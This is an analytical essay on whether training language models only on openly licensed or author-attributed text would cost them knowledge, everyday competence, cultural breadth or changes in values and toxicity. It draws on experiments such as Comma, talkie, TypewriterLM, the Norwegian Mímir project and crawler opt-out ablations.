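Comma could probably have done better, perhaps with a larger supply of openly licensed text. The team trained the two-trillion-token model by going through the one-trillion-token mixture about twice, so the model saw some sources as many as 16 times. Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for only about four passes. But the models most directly comparable to Comma all date from 2023 and 2024, so matching them is weak evidence that openly licensed text could support a leading model of 2026.

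There doesn't seem to be a test at that scale. Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in 2025, comes closest in size. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers used publicly available web text, whether or not it was openly licensed, and removed sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers, even from archives collected before the refusal. Apertus shows that developers can respect opt-outs when training a large model, but it doesn't test training on openly licensed text alone.

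### Government text and library text

KL3M comes closest to testing a very narrow institution rule, because nearly all of it is government and legal text. Its small model did worse than FineWeb's on all five tests in the first table. It kept about half of FineWeb's margin over guessing on school science, but only about a fifth on HellaSwag, where it beat guessing by 5 points compared with FineWeb's 23. Regulations and court filings evidently contain more about school science topics, such as heat and gravity, than about everyday activities, such as washing a dog.

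A realistic institution rule would do better than KL3M because it would admit newspapers, universities and publishers, whose text covers far more of ordinary life. KL3M mainly shows that a large amount of accountable text can still be poor training data if it all comes from one kind of institution.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more varied collection of about two trillion tokens in many languages, most of them in the public domain. Much of the text comes from old books and newspapers, official documents, research papers and program code. The collection also includes Wikidata, a database of facts, rewritten as simple statements such as one giving Franz Liszt's citizenship as the Kingdom of Hungary. Langlais and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus, and found that the two collections had less than 2 percent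 of the pages in common.

Common Corpus scored well below Comma in the English tests, but the comparison is a little unfair because much of Common Corpus is in other languages. The Open License Corpus, which is in English, scored about as low on HellaSwag, at 33.8. It was made for SILO, a model that looks up legally riskier text instead of training on it.

Langlais and colleagues also trained their own models and tested them in several languages. The larger one, with 1.2 billion parameters, chose the grammatical version of a sentence over an ungrammatical one 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.9 percent for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On choosing the right ending for a short story, where guessing gives 50 percent, their model scored 52.6 and Gemma 59.4. On choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, their model scored 54.1 and Gemma 59.3. This isn't a controlled test, because the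 two models differ in much more than their training text. But the results fit the pattern in English, where models trained on openly licensed text do well on academic subjects and less well on predicting what usually happens next.

### Models trained on old print

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same design and amount of computation.

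Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half.

They suspect the rest has two causes, poor transcription and a different range of subjects. Conventional software makes many mistakes when it reads old print from scanned pages. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "City" became "Cit4" and most of the surrounding words were worse. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

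A developer who chose signed text today would face few scanning errors, because most modern text is digital from the start. Talkie's gap has at least three causes that an attribution rule would not reproduce: missing modern facts, scanning errors and old-fashioned wording. Only the range of subjects publishers chose to print is relevant to such a rule, and talkie's results don't isolate its effect.

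A second model allows the wording to be examined separately. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The model scored only 36.1 on the standard version of HellaSwag.

Luo and colleagues then removed the test questions that required knowledge from after 1800, leaving 5,362 about fairly timeless activities such as cooking, fishing, animal care and family life. Next, they used Claude to rewrite questions from this set in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. This gave 2,048 reworded questions.

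| Model | Standard HellaSwag | Timeless activities | Timeless activities, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (text to 1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern text, 2019) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern text, 2025) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics hardly changed the scores, but rewording the test changed them a lot, raising TypewriterLM's score and lowering those of both modern models. Talkie was 16 points behind Qwen3-4B on the standard test but less than 2 points behind on the reworded one.

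This comparison is imperfect because Talkie has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, while Qwen trained on far more text, and an AI's rewrite may change how hard a question is. Still, it is good evidence that HellaSwag partly measures familiarity with how people write on the modern web. A model can apparently learn a fair amount about cooking and fishing from published books and newspapers, without blogs or forums.

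Some of Comma's 12-point deficit may also reflect style instead of missing knowledge, because research papers and patents are modern but rarely read like a wikiHow guide. Nobody seems to have tested this by rewriting HellaSwag in the style of a journal article, so we can't yet attribute the whole deficit to missing knowledge.

### What old print leaves out about its own time

Models trained on old print also have little usable knowledge of the past. Luo and colleagues asked several models about events from Wikipedia's historical timelines. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and other correct information for 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent.

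Some of this is a failure to answer rather than a lack of knowledge. Before it was trained in conversation, talkie got only 2.9 percent right. The choice of events also favours models trained on modern text. Luo and colleagues kept only events that a current Google model could already describe, so the list reflects what later writers thought was worth remembering. A journalist in 1890 could hardly have known which events those would be.

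*Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, found a similar split. The basic version of talkie did best in every category when models were compared on the probability they assigned to authentic answers from the period. In other results, though, its chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini is a far stronger model in general, so its lead can't come only from its sources. Still, the gap suggests that later books, articles and web pages preserve a great deal about the past.

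Some people never got into print. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus is mostly American and British and doesn't represent other English-speaking regions. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious methodological and historical distortions in Talkie.

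### Errors in good records

These projects also test the accuracy of provenance records in practice, because a single misdated document can give a model information it shouldn't have. Levine and colleagues built a program to detect text from after 1930, but talkie still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to library records. The records dated books by the year of printing, but could date a journal by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a publication from before 1913. This is how TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such leaks affected less than 1 percent of the later events in their tests. But the records came from a leading research library, and a rule based on authors would also rely on records created for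 another purpose.

Better records are possible on a modest scale. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Its self-funded author published the corpus with a record of every document's provenance and a review of the rights in each source. Old books are easier to document, though, because they usually have a title page and an existing library catalogue entry.

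### How much carries over to a named-person rule

A rule that every text must come from a named person would replace most of the forums, chats and wikis in Comma's training data, about 30 percent of its tokens, with signed journalism, recent books and signed blogs.

A model trained under a named-person rule would probably have a smaller deficit than Comma on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test knowledge of everyday activities. Comma seems to lack blogs and tutorials, and the rule would allow those that are signed. Novels and memoirs also describe people cooking, travelling and looking after animals.

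Training only on attributable sources would probably make a model worse at programming and troubleshooting. It would exclude most Stack Exchange and GitHub discussions, which may account for much of Comma's 18-point lead over Llama 2 on HumanEval.

The models trained on old print are closer to what an institution rule would produce, and their scores on the reworded HellaSwag are mildly encouraging for such a rule. A modern version would have newer facts and cleaner text, so it should do considerably better than talkie on knowledge.

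All these tests are poor at detecting the loss of practical advice. Even a PIQA question includes both answers, so the model only has to recognise the better one.

The Common Pile would allow a closer experiment because its sources are separate and labelled. A developer could train one small model on the existing mixture and another on a version that replaces the forums, chats and wikis with signed articles and books. The developer could then test both models on repair problems as well as the usual quizzes.

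## What happens when particular sources are removed from the training data?

The Common Pile and talkie's old books differ from ordinary web text in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which missing source made a model worse. An ablation that removes or adds one kind of source gives a clearer answer. When researchers removed more than a thousand news publishers from a corpus, the model's average test score hardly changed, apparently because so many other pages repeat the news. Knowledge that only a few pages contain is easier to lose, but standard tests include so few questions about it that the loss would barely affect the average.

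### Removing sites that refuse AI crawlers

Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the crawl, so older archives contain many pages from sites that have since refused AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, checked the files again in January 2025 and removed all such sites from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. For a third version, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4 percent. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

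| Test | All sites | Without opted-out sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| WinoGrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without WinoGrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The filtered model's tiny lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to and on which guessing scores 50. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by the same tiny amount. Neither lead means much, because scores vary even between models trained on the same text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of similar size three times on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the documents. For some corpora, the standard deviation between these runs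 reached 2 points on most tests.

In other tests, the model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting claims deliberately altered to be misleading. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common on the scientific and medical sites that opted out, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims.

They also took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and restored one group of those sites for the last 100 billion tokens. Restoring medical sites raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring news sites made no clear difference to its score on questions drawn from Reuters articles, which was 65.1 before and 64.6 after. But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites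 only about 1 billion, so the news sites had much less chance to affect the score.

The length of training seems to matter too. In a run of only 100 billion tokens, restoring the medical sites did not improve the score on biomedical questions (57.4 before, 57.0 after). A short experiment could therefore miss a loss that matters in a fully trained model.

A named-author rule should cause less of this medical loss, because the sites in question include journals whose papers carry their authors' names.

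### News gets repeated, forum answers mostly don't

Fan and colleagues attribute the lack of effect from removing news sites to republication elsewhere. To check for it, they searched both versions of the corpus for runs of 50 words that also appear on the *New York Times* website. In the full corpus, 0.354 percent of documents contained such a run. In the version without the sites that refused crawlers, including the *Times*, 0.267 percent still did, about three quarters of the original share.

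Some of the copies were on unexpected sites. An article about a quantum computing laboratory set up by Google and NASA remained on a personal website. An Associated Press report on an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan had appeared on both Medical Xpress, which disallows crawlers, and the site of the newspaper *Hamodia*. Exact matching undercounts repetition because it misses pages that report the same news in different words.

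An opt-out filter removes the original article but leaves copies of it. A named-author rule would do roughly the reverse, keeping the signed article and removing copies on anonymous blogs. Either way, at least one version of a widely reported event should remain, so for news, the evidence from opt-out filters applies fairly well to a named-author rule.

Republication protects news text when its source is removed, but that protection seems not to extend to the forum text a named-author rule would remove. The same search also found matches with Stack Exchange, and after filtering they were still 65 percent as common as before. But when Fan and colleagues read the matching documents, they found mostly forum answers that quoted something else, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" or a page by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Other sites were copying Poe and Knuth, not the forum's own answers.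 However, somebody who learns a repair on a forum may describe it elsewhere in their own words, and a search for 50 identical words wouldn't find that.

Even news articles contain details that few other sources repeat. To test whether models knew such details, the team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from *Times* articles. Guessing would score 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored 28.9 percent, the model without opted-out sites 27.5 percent, and the model without news publishers 27.3 percent. Both filtered models scored lower, as expected, but with 1,000 questions each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

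More tellingly, none of these models had learned many of the details the questions tested. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7 percent of the questions correctly without seeing the articles. It had also generated the questions, which may have helped, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had learned so few of these details that removing the articles could hardly lower its score.

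### Adding books and newspapers in Norway

In 2023 Norwegian publishers demanded compensation for any use of their texts in language models, and the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to find out how much those texts contribute. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the 17 models produced by the resulting Mímir project, each with 7 billion parameters.

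The base corpus held 40 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, program code and freely usable books and newspapers. The extended corpus added 27 billion words of books and newspapers that publishers control, plus about 15 billion words of code and text, mostly in other languages, to keep the languages in proportion. Because of that second addition, the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the publishers' books and newspapers. The researchers also trained the finished base model further on one group of protected texts at a time. The table gives scores for nine skills, each from 0 to 100.

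| Skill | Base | Extended | Base + newspapers | Base + nonfiction books | Base + fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 69.5 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
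| Norwegian grammar, commas and idioms | 38.3 | 47.6 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| **Total** | 414.0 | 441.8 | 440.4 | 427.4 | 408.2 |

Adding newspapers improved the base model's overall performance by 6.4 percent and adding nonfiction books improved it by 3.2 percent, while adding fiction made it 1.4 percent worse. These figures make the added texts look somewhat more useful than they were, because the models trained on them also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model.

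The newspapers' gain is very uneven. Norwegian grammar, commas and idioms improved by 20 points and translation by 11. On the other seven skills taken together, the model with newspapers scored about 5 points lower than the base model. Its world knowledge rose by only half a point. Newspapers evidently taught it to write better Norwegian, but they added few facts that these tests could detect, much as in the English experiments. (The base corpus already contained over 3 billion words of freely usable newspapers, so many of the facts may have been there.)

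The case against fiction is weak. Adding fiction improved the model's common sense, its judging of reviews and the variety of its writing. It lowered the total score because a point of translation counts the same as a point of variety, and because none of the tests involves writing a story. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests that would give fiction a fair chance. They write that fiction was the only addition with a negative effect, but in their full scores the model trained with translated books also falls below the base model, by about 1 percent.

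Protected text gave almost no benefit when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The extended corpus added less than 3 points in total, compared with 28 for models trained from scratch. Mistral's training data may already have included similar books and newspapers, or extra text may help less once a model has been trained on a lot. Nobody outside the company can settle this, because Mistral doesn't disclose its training data.

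About two thirds of the words that Mímir added to the extended corpus came from published books and newspapers, as did all the words it added one group at a time. A rule requiring a named author or institution would keep most of this text. Mímir's results are therefore modest evidence that such text is worth having, at least in a small language. They provide little evidence about the effect of removing unsigned text, because the training data for every model in the project included web pages.

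### Forums, blogs and opinions

No 2026 experiment seems to remove only forums or only blogs from a large corpus. The closest evidence is in *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), which sorted web pages by register, or kind of text, and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each register.

The model trained on how-to pages beat almost all the others on HellaSwag and PIQA, the tests of everyday activities, but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Opinion writing, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, gave the fourth-best average. News articles gave one of the worst averages, though they helped on MMLU. In Mímir, newspapers mostly improved grammar and translation, which these English tests don't measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

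Myntti and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of registers. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions greatly improved the average score, while adding discussion forums to a larger mixture lowered it significantly. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so adding a register left less room for the others. Forums may have lowered the score only because they replaced more useful pages.

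This result may make a named-author rule look better than it is, since forums are what the rule would remove most thoroughly. The mixture that Wettig and colleagues predicted would be best, using their WebOrganizer system, favoured question-and-answer forums but cut comment sections and general discussion by a quarter. Myntti and colleagues put all discussion forums into one category, so a large amount of chat may have obscured a small amount of useful troubleshooting. A named-author rule can't separate troubleshooting from chat either, because people write both under usernames.

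The WebOrganizer results also show how much a source's measured value depends on the test. The mixture predicted to be best for HellaSwag alone raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2 percent of the text and personal blogs from 22.9 to 31.5 percent. The mixture predicted to be best for MMLU alone raised academic writing from 2.7 to 16.8 percent.

Wettig and colleagues then trained larger models on these mixtures:

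- The HellaSwag mixture raised the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 60.6, and MMLU from 30.3 to 31.1.
- The MMLU mixture raised MMLU to 32.0 but lowered HellaSwag to 56.3.
- A mixture aimed at both tests, and adjusted by topic as well as format, raised the average over nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6.

That last gain is far larger than any change from removing news, so choosing what to include can matter more than losing one source. But the mixture for both tests included no user reviews. Neither test has questions about whether a particular hotel is noisy or a particular dishwasher breaks down, so the method did not select for pages with that information.

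### How many documents a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied this problem at the level of single facts. They took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample they read contained enough information to answer the question, and another quarter or so contained some of it.

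Models answered questions correctly more often when the training data contained more relevant documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent of questions right when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55 percent when there were around 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

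Kandpal and colleagues also ran an ablation. They chose questions with varying numbers of relevant documents in the training data, deleted all of those documents, about 30 percent of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly fell on questions that had few, because the original model already got most of them wrong. The small drop doesn't show that rare documents are unimportant, since the original model was too weak to have learned from them.

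Suppose now that an admissibility rule keeps 10 percent of documents. A fact in 10,000 documents is left with about 1,000, while a fact in 20 documents is left with about 2. Those are averages, and for rare facts luck matters. If each document has an independent chance *a* of being attributable, the chance that a fact in *n* documents disappears completely is

(1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Documents with the fact | Average number left if 10% are attributable | Chance that none is left | Chance that none is left if 30% are attributable |
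|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A model may fail to recall a fact that remains in its training data. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. On that slope, going from 10,000 documents to 1,000 would lower accuracy from about 55 to 45 percent, and going from 20 to 2 would lower it from about 28 to 18 percent. A current model is much stronger and probably answers nearly all the common questions with either 10,000 or 1,000 documents, so it should lose mostly rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions, but they extrapolated from 2022 models, which are a poor basis for forecasting how today's models would perform.

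A developer with less text could train on it more times, which Kandpal and colleagues suggest as a way to make models memorise more. Extra passes might help a model learn a fact that only two of the remaining documents mention, but they can't help with a fact that none of them mention.

Because it assumes independence, the table also overstates how much local knowledge would survive. Documents about one subject tend to come from the same sort of writer. If 20 people describe a dangerous current in an estuary, a named-author rule would keep all 20 documents if they were articles in a scientific journal but none if they were posts on an anglers' forum, whatever share of the whole web is signed.

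The loss would hardly change scores on standard tests. TriviaQA, one of the two quiz collections in the study, mostly asks about facts found in 100 to 100,000 documents. If 2 percent of a test's questions concern rare facts, and a model's accuracy on them falls from 20 to 5 percent, the model loses three quarters of its correct answers to those questions, but its average score falls by only 0.3 points. Fan and colleagues found a difference of the same size between their filtered and unfiltered models, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

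### A test with rare local facts

No experiment has yet trained one model only on text with named authors and another on a random sample of equal size, then tested both on things that only a few people have written down. Most of the difficulty would be in writing the test questions.

Researchers could collect test questions by asking people in many places and trades what they know that a newcomer wouldn't, such as which road floods or which part fails first on a certain boiler. Questions taken from Wikipedia or newspapers would make the filter look harmless, because published sources already cover those facts. Other locals could check the answers. The researchers would wait until then to search the full corpus, count the documents for each fact and see how many the filter removed. The models should answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

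A thousand questions would probably be enough. A fall in accuracy from 10 to 5 percent would be about four times the sampling error, though the researchers would still need to train each model more than once to rule out chance differences between training runs.

Part of this could be tested cheaply now, without training any new models. Magnusson and colleagues have released models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes and with three random starts. One corpus is Dolma and another is Dolma without its Reddit posts, so anyone could ask both sets of models local questions. The largest models have only 1 billion parameters and would get most of the questions wrong, but researchers could compare the probabilities they give to the right answers, which can differ even when both models answer wrongly. Magnusson and colleagues found that, in small models, such probabilities predict which corpus will be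 better for a larger model at least as well as the number of correct answers does. A null result would still be hard to interpret, because Dolma's ordinary web pages include many other forums.

Researchers can also estimate the influence of documents without removing any. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used copies of models saved at different points in training to calculate how far each sampled passage moved the model towards its final state. Literature was more influential early in training, and science and technology later. Researchers could use the same calculation to compare signed and unsigned passages. But a post about one estuary might barely change the model overall and still be its only source on that estuary.

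Nishida and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the passages that most influence a model's answer don't always state the relevant fact. Deleting unsigned text might therefore weaken a model's knowledge of a fact even where a signed source for it remains, and counting the documents that state the fact wouldn't reveal this.

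## How does source selection change a model's values and the people it understands?

A rule about sources can change a model's opinions even where the facts survive, because pretraining treats both as text to predict. Suppose that seven in ten sentences in a corpus that begin "Rent control is" go on to praise it, and the other three criticise it. If the model gives praise a probability of *p*, its average penalty for that choice is

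−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 0.7, so without other clues the model learns to reproduce the mix of opinions in its corpus. With a clue, such as the name of a landlords' association at the top of the page, it learns a different mix. A newly pretrained model therefore has no single set of values. It can imitate many kinds of people, and is presumably best at imitating those who wrote a lot of the corpus.

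A model may also understand people less well if its corpus includes them only as subjects, not as speakers. A council report might record that forty tenants complained of damp, while a tenant on a forum writes that the coats at the back of the wardrobe have gone furry. A model trained only on the report would know that tenants have damp homes, but might be slower to recognise damp when a user mentions furry coats. A named-person rule and an institution rule would both tend to exclude tenants' own accounts, because journalists sign their articles and councils answer for their reports, while most tenants post under usernames.

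### Whose writing quality filters prefer

Nobody seems to have measured which social groups an attribution rule would exclude. The closest studies are about quality filters, which a developer would probably keep using alongside such a rule.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for its 2020 model GPT-3. The filter learns to tell books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit apart from random web pages, then estimates the chance that a new document belongs with the first group. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and education data. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with a score about one percentage point higher:

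- 14 more people in every hundred living in urban areas
- 17 more adults in every hundred with a degree
- homes worth twice as much
- a school with four times as many students

Combined, these effects would put a school in a wholly urban county, with homes worth four times as much and 50 more graduates per hundred adults, about 12 points above a school in a wholly rural one. But all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a weak predictor of its paper's score.

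Subject matter made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food. Using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, so the filter slightly disfavoured people speaking for themselves. It also gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so it didn't favour accuracy.

School newspapers usually print the student's name, and the school is responsible for the paper. A rule requiring either a named person or a responsible institution would therefore admit most of these articles, and the filter would introduce the bias afterwards.

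In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a much larger sample, 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the creator's interests, occupation and location from that page, then tested ten filters on another page from the same site. Nearly every filter kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', even on the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. One set of rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations', partly because organisations publish many short, repetitive product pages.

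The differences between occupations were larger. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the tenth of pages that scored highest on a GPT-3-style filter, they kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they lost 33 percent of home inspectors' pages. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20 percent of pages by people who called themselves "momma", and favoured composers and conductors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, but this effect was small, and topic affected scores more than most other features of a site did.

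Geography mattered most in the programs that check whether a page is in English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with Eastern Asia as a page connected with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed languages. Others were in English, but the program misclassified them because they contained local names. A country's wealth was not clearly related to its scores.

A home inspector's website probably gives the inspector's name, so a named-person rule would keep many of the pages that these filters disfavour, but not a home owner's description of a cracked wall posted under a username. Both studies examine only the corpus, and neither trains a model to test whether filtering makes it understand home inspectors or rural teenagers less well.

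### News, social media and political leaning

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on news or Reddit posts from the political left, centre or right. They removed posts that looked hateful. Each copy then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores social and economic values separately, from −10 to 10.

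Training on left-leaning text generally moved the model left, and training on right-leaning text moved it right. Reddit moved its social values by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. The largest shift, from 2.97 to −3.03, came from left-leaning Reddit posts. By Feng and colleagues' averages, Reddit also moved economic values more than news did, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61, although they write that news had more influence on those values. Most shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

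This is fairly close to a named-person rule, which would keep most of the news and drop most of Reddit. It suggests that the rule would remove text with an unusually strong effect on a model's social values. It doesn't predict which way those values would shift, because that depends on which Reddit communities a corpus contains. The quiz also has well-known faults, including vague statements and a focus on Western debates.

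Feng and colleagues also trained the copies to detect hate speech, and the choice of text affected how well they recognised it when it targeted different groups. On hate speech against Black people, both left-leaning copies scored about 89.9, the right-leaning news copy 88.8 and the right-leaning Reddit copy 88.0. They conclude that right-leaning models are better at spotting hate speech against men and white people, but the right-leaning Reddit copy was the worst of the four on men, at 83.7. Combining the copies produced a score of 90.2 on one hate speech dataset, compared with 88.8 for the best single copy. This is modest evidence for keeping a variety of viewpoints, including some that a developer dislikes.

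Ordinary choices between corpora seem to make less difference to a model's politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify about 1.4 million documents from the training data of three openly documented models. The pretraining text contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On each of the eight policy issues examined, such as migration and welfare, the corpora leaned the same way despite their different filters.

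The models' positions closely matched those in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ceron and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the training text caused the models' positions. The corpora's positions also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would match almost any of them, whichever one it had trained on.

An attribution rule would remove much more text than the filters in that study, and could shift the balance more. Favouring journalism probably wouldn't be enough to reverse the balance, because a separate count of news outlets in three of the corpora leaned the same way. A corpus of institutional text might also make a model's answers more favourable to governments, but that is a separate question from whether they lean left or right.

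### Would excluding anonymous text improve a model's conduct?

The best argument for an attribution rule in this area is that people write things anonymously that they would be ashamed to sign. A model trained without anonymous insults and threats should be less likely to produce them. Developers already act on similar reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering sexual and similar material out of the pretraining text and removing sensitive personal data from it.

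However, anonymity is a poor predictor of which text is offensive. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. They used a program called Perspective to score toxicity, defined as profanity, sexual content, insults and threats. Books scored as the most toxic source in the Pile. Removing them reduced the model's toxic output by about 6 percent, while removing the social category, which includes discussion sites, changed it by less than half a percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the social category was only 1.2 percent of the corpus. Even so, a rule that required a named person would keep most books, the source with the highest toxicity score.

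A high toxicity score doesn't always mean that a text is abusive. A novel may contain swearing and cruelty for good reasons. Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective's ratings match the attitudes of annotators who find African-American dialects more toxic. The 2023 survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* cites two studies in which toxicity filtering marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities.

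Filtering out toxic text can also make a model worse at recognising toxic language, which counting its insults would not reveal. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising it. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic text instead of the most toxic. A model needs to recognise toxic language to moderate comments, or to understand a teenager who quotes a bully's message.

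In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case with posts from 4chan, the site where the superpermutation proof appeared. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying proportions of posts from a board known for its abuse. The table compares two of these models before and after applying several methods for reducing toxicity. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

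| Method of correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues found that the 4chan posts gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan posts. Beyond 10 percent, extra 4chan posts began to reduce the benefit.

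Supporters of exclusion are right about the uncorrected model, which became more toxic with 4chan in its training data and would presumably be less toxic without it. But the public mostly uses corrected models, and the corrected model became less toxic when 4chan was included. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and 4chan isn't typical of anonymous writing, which also includes forums for people with kidney disease.

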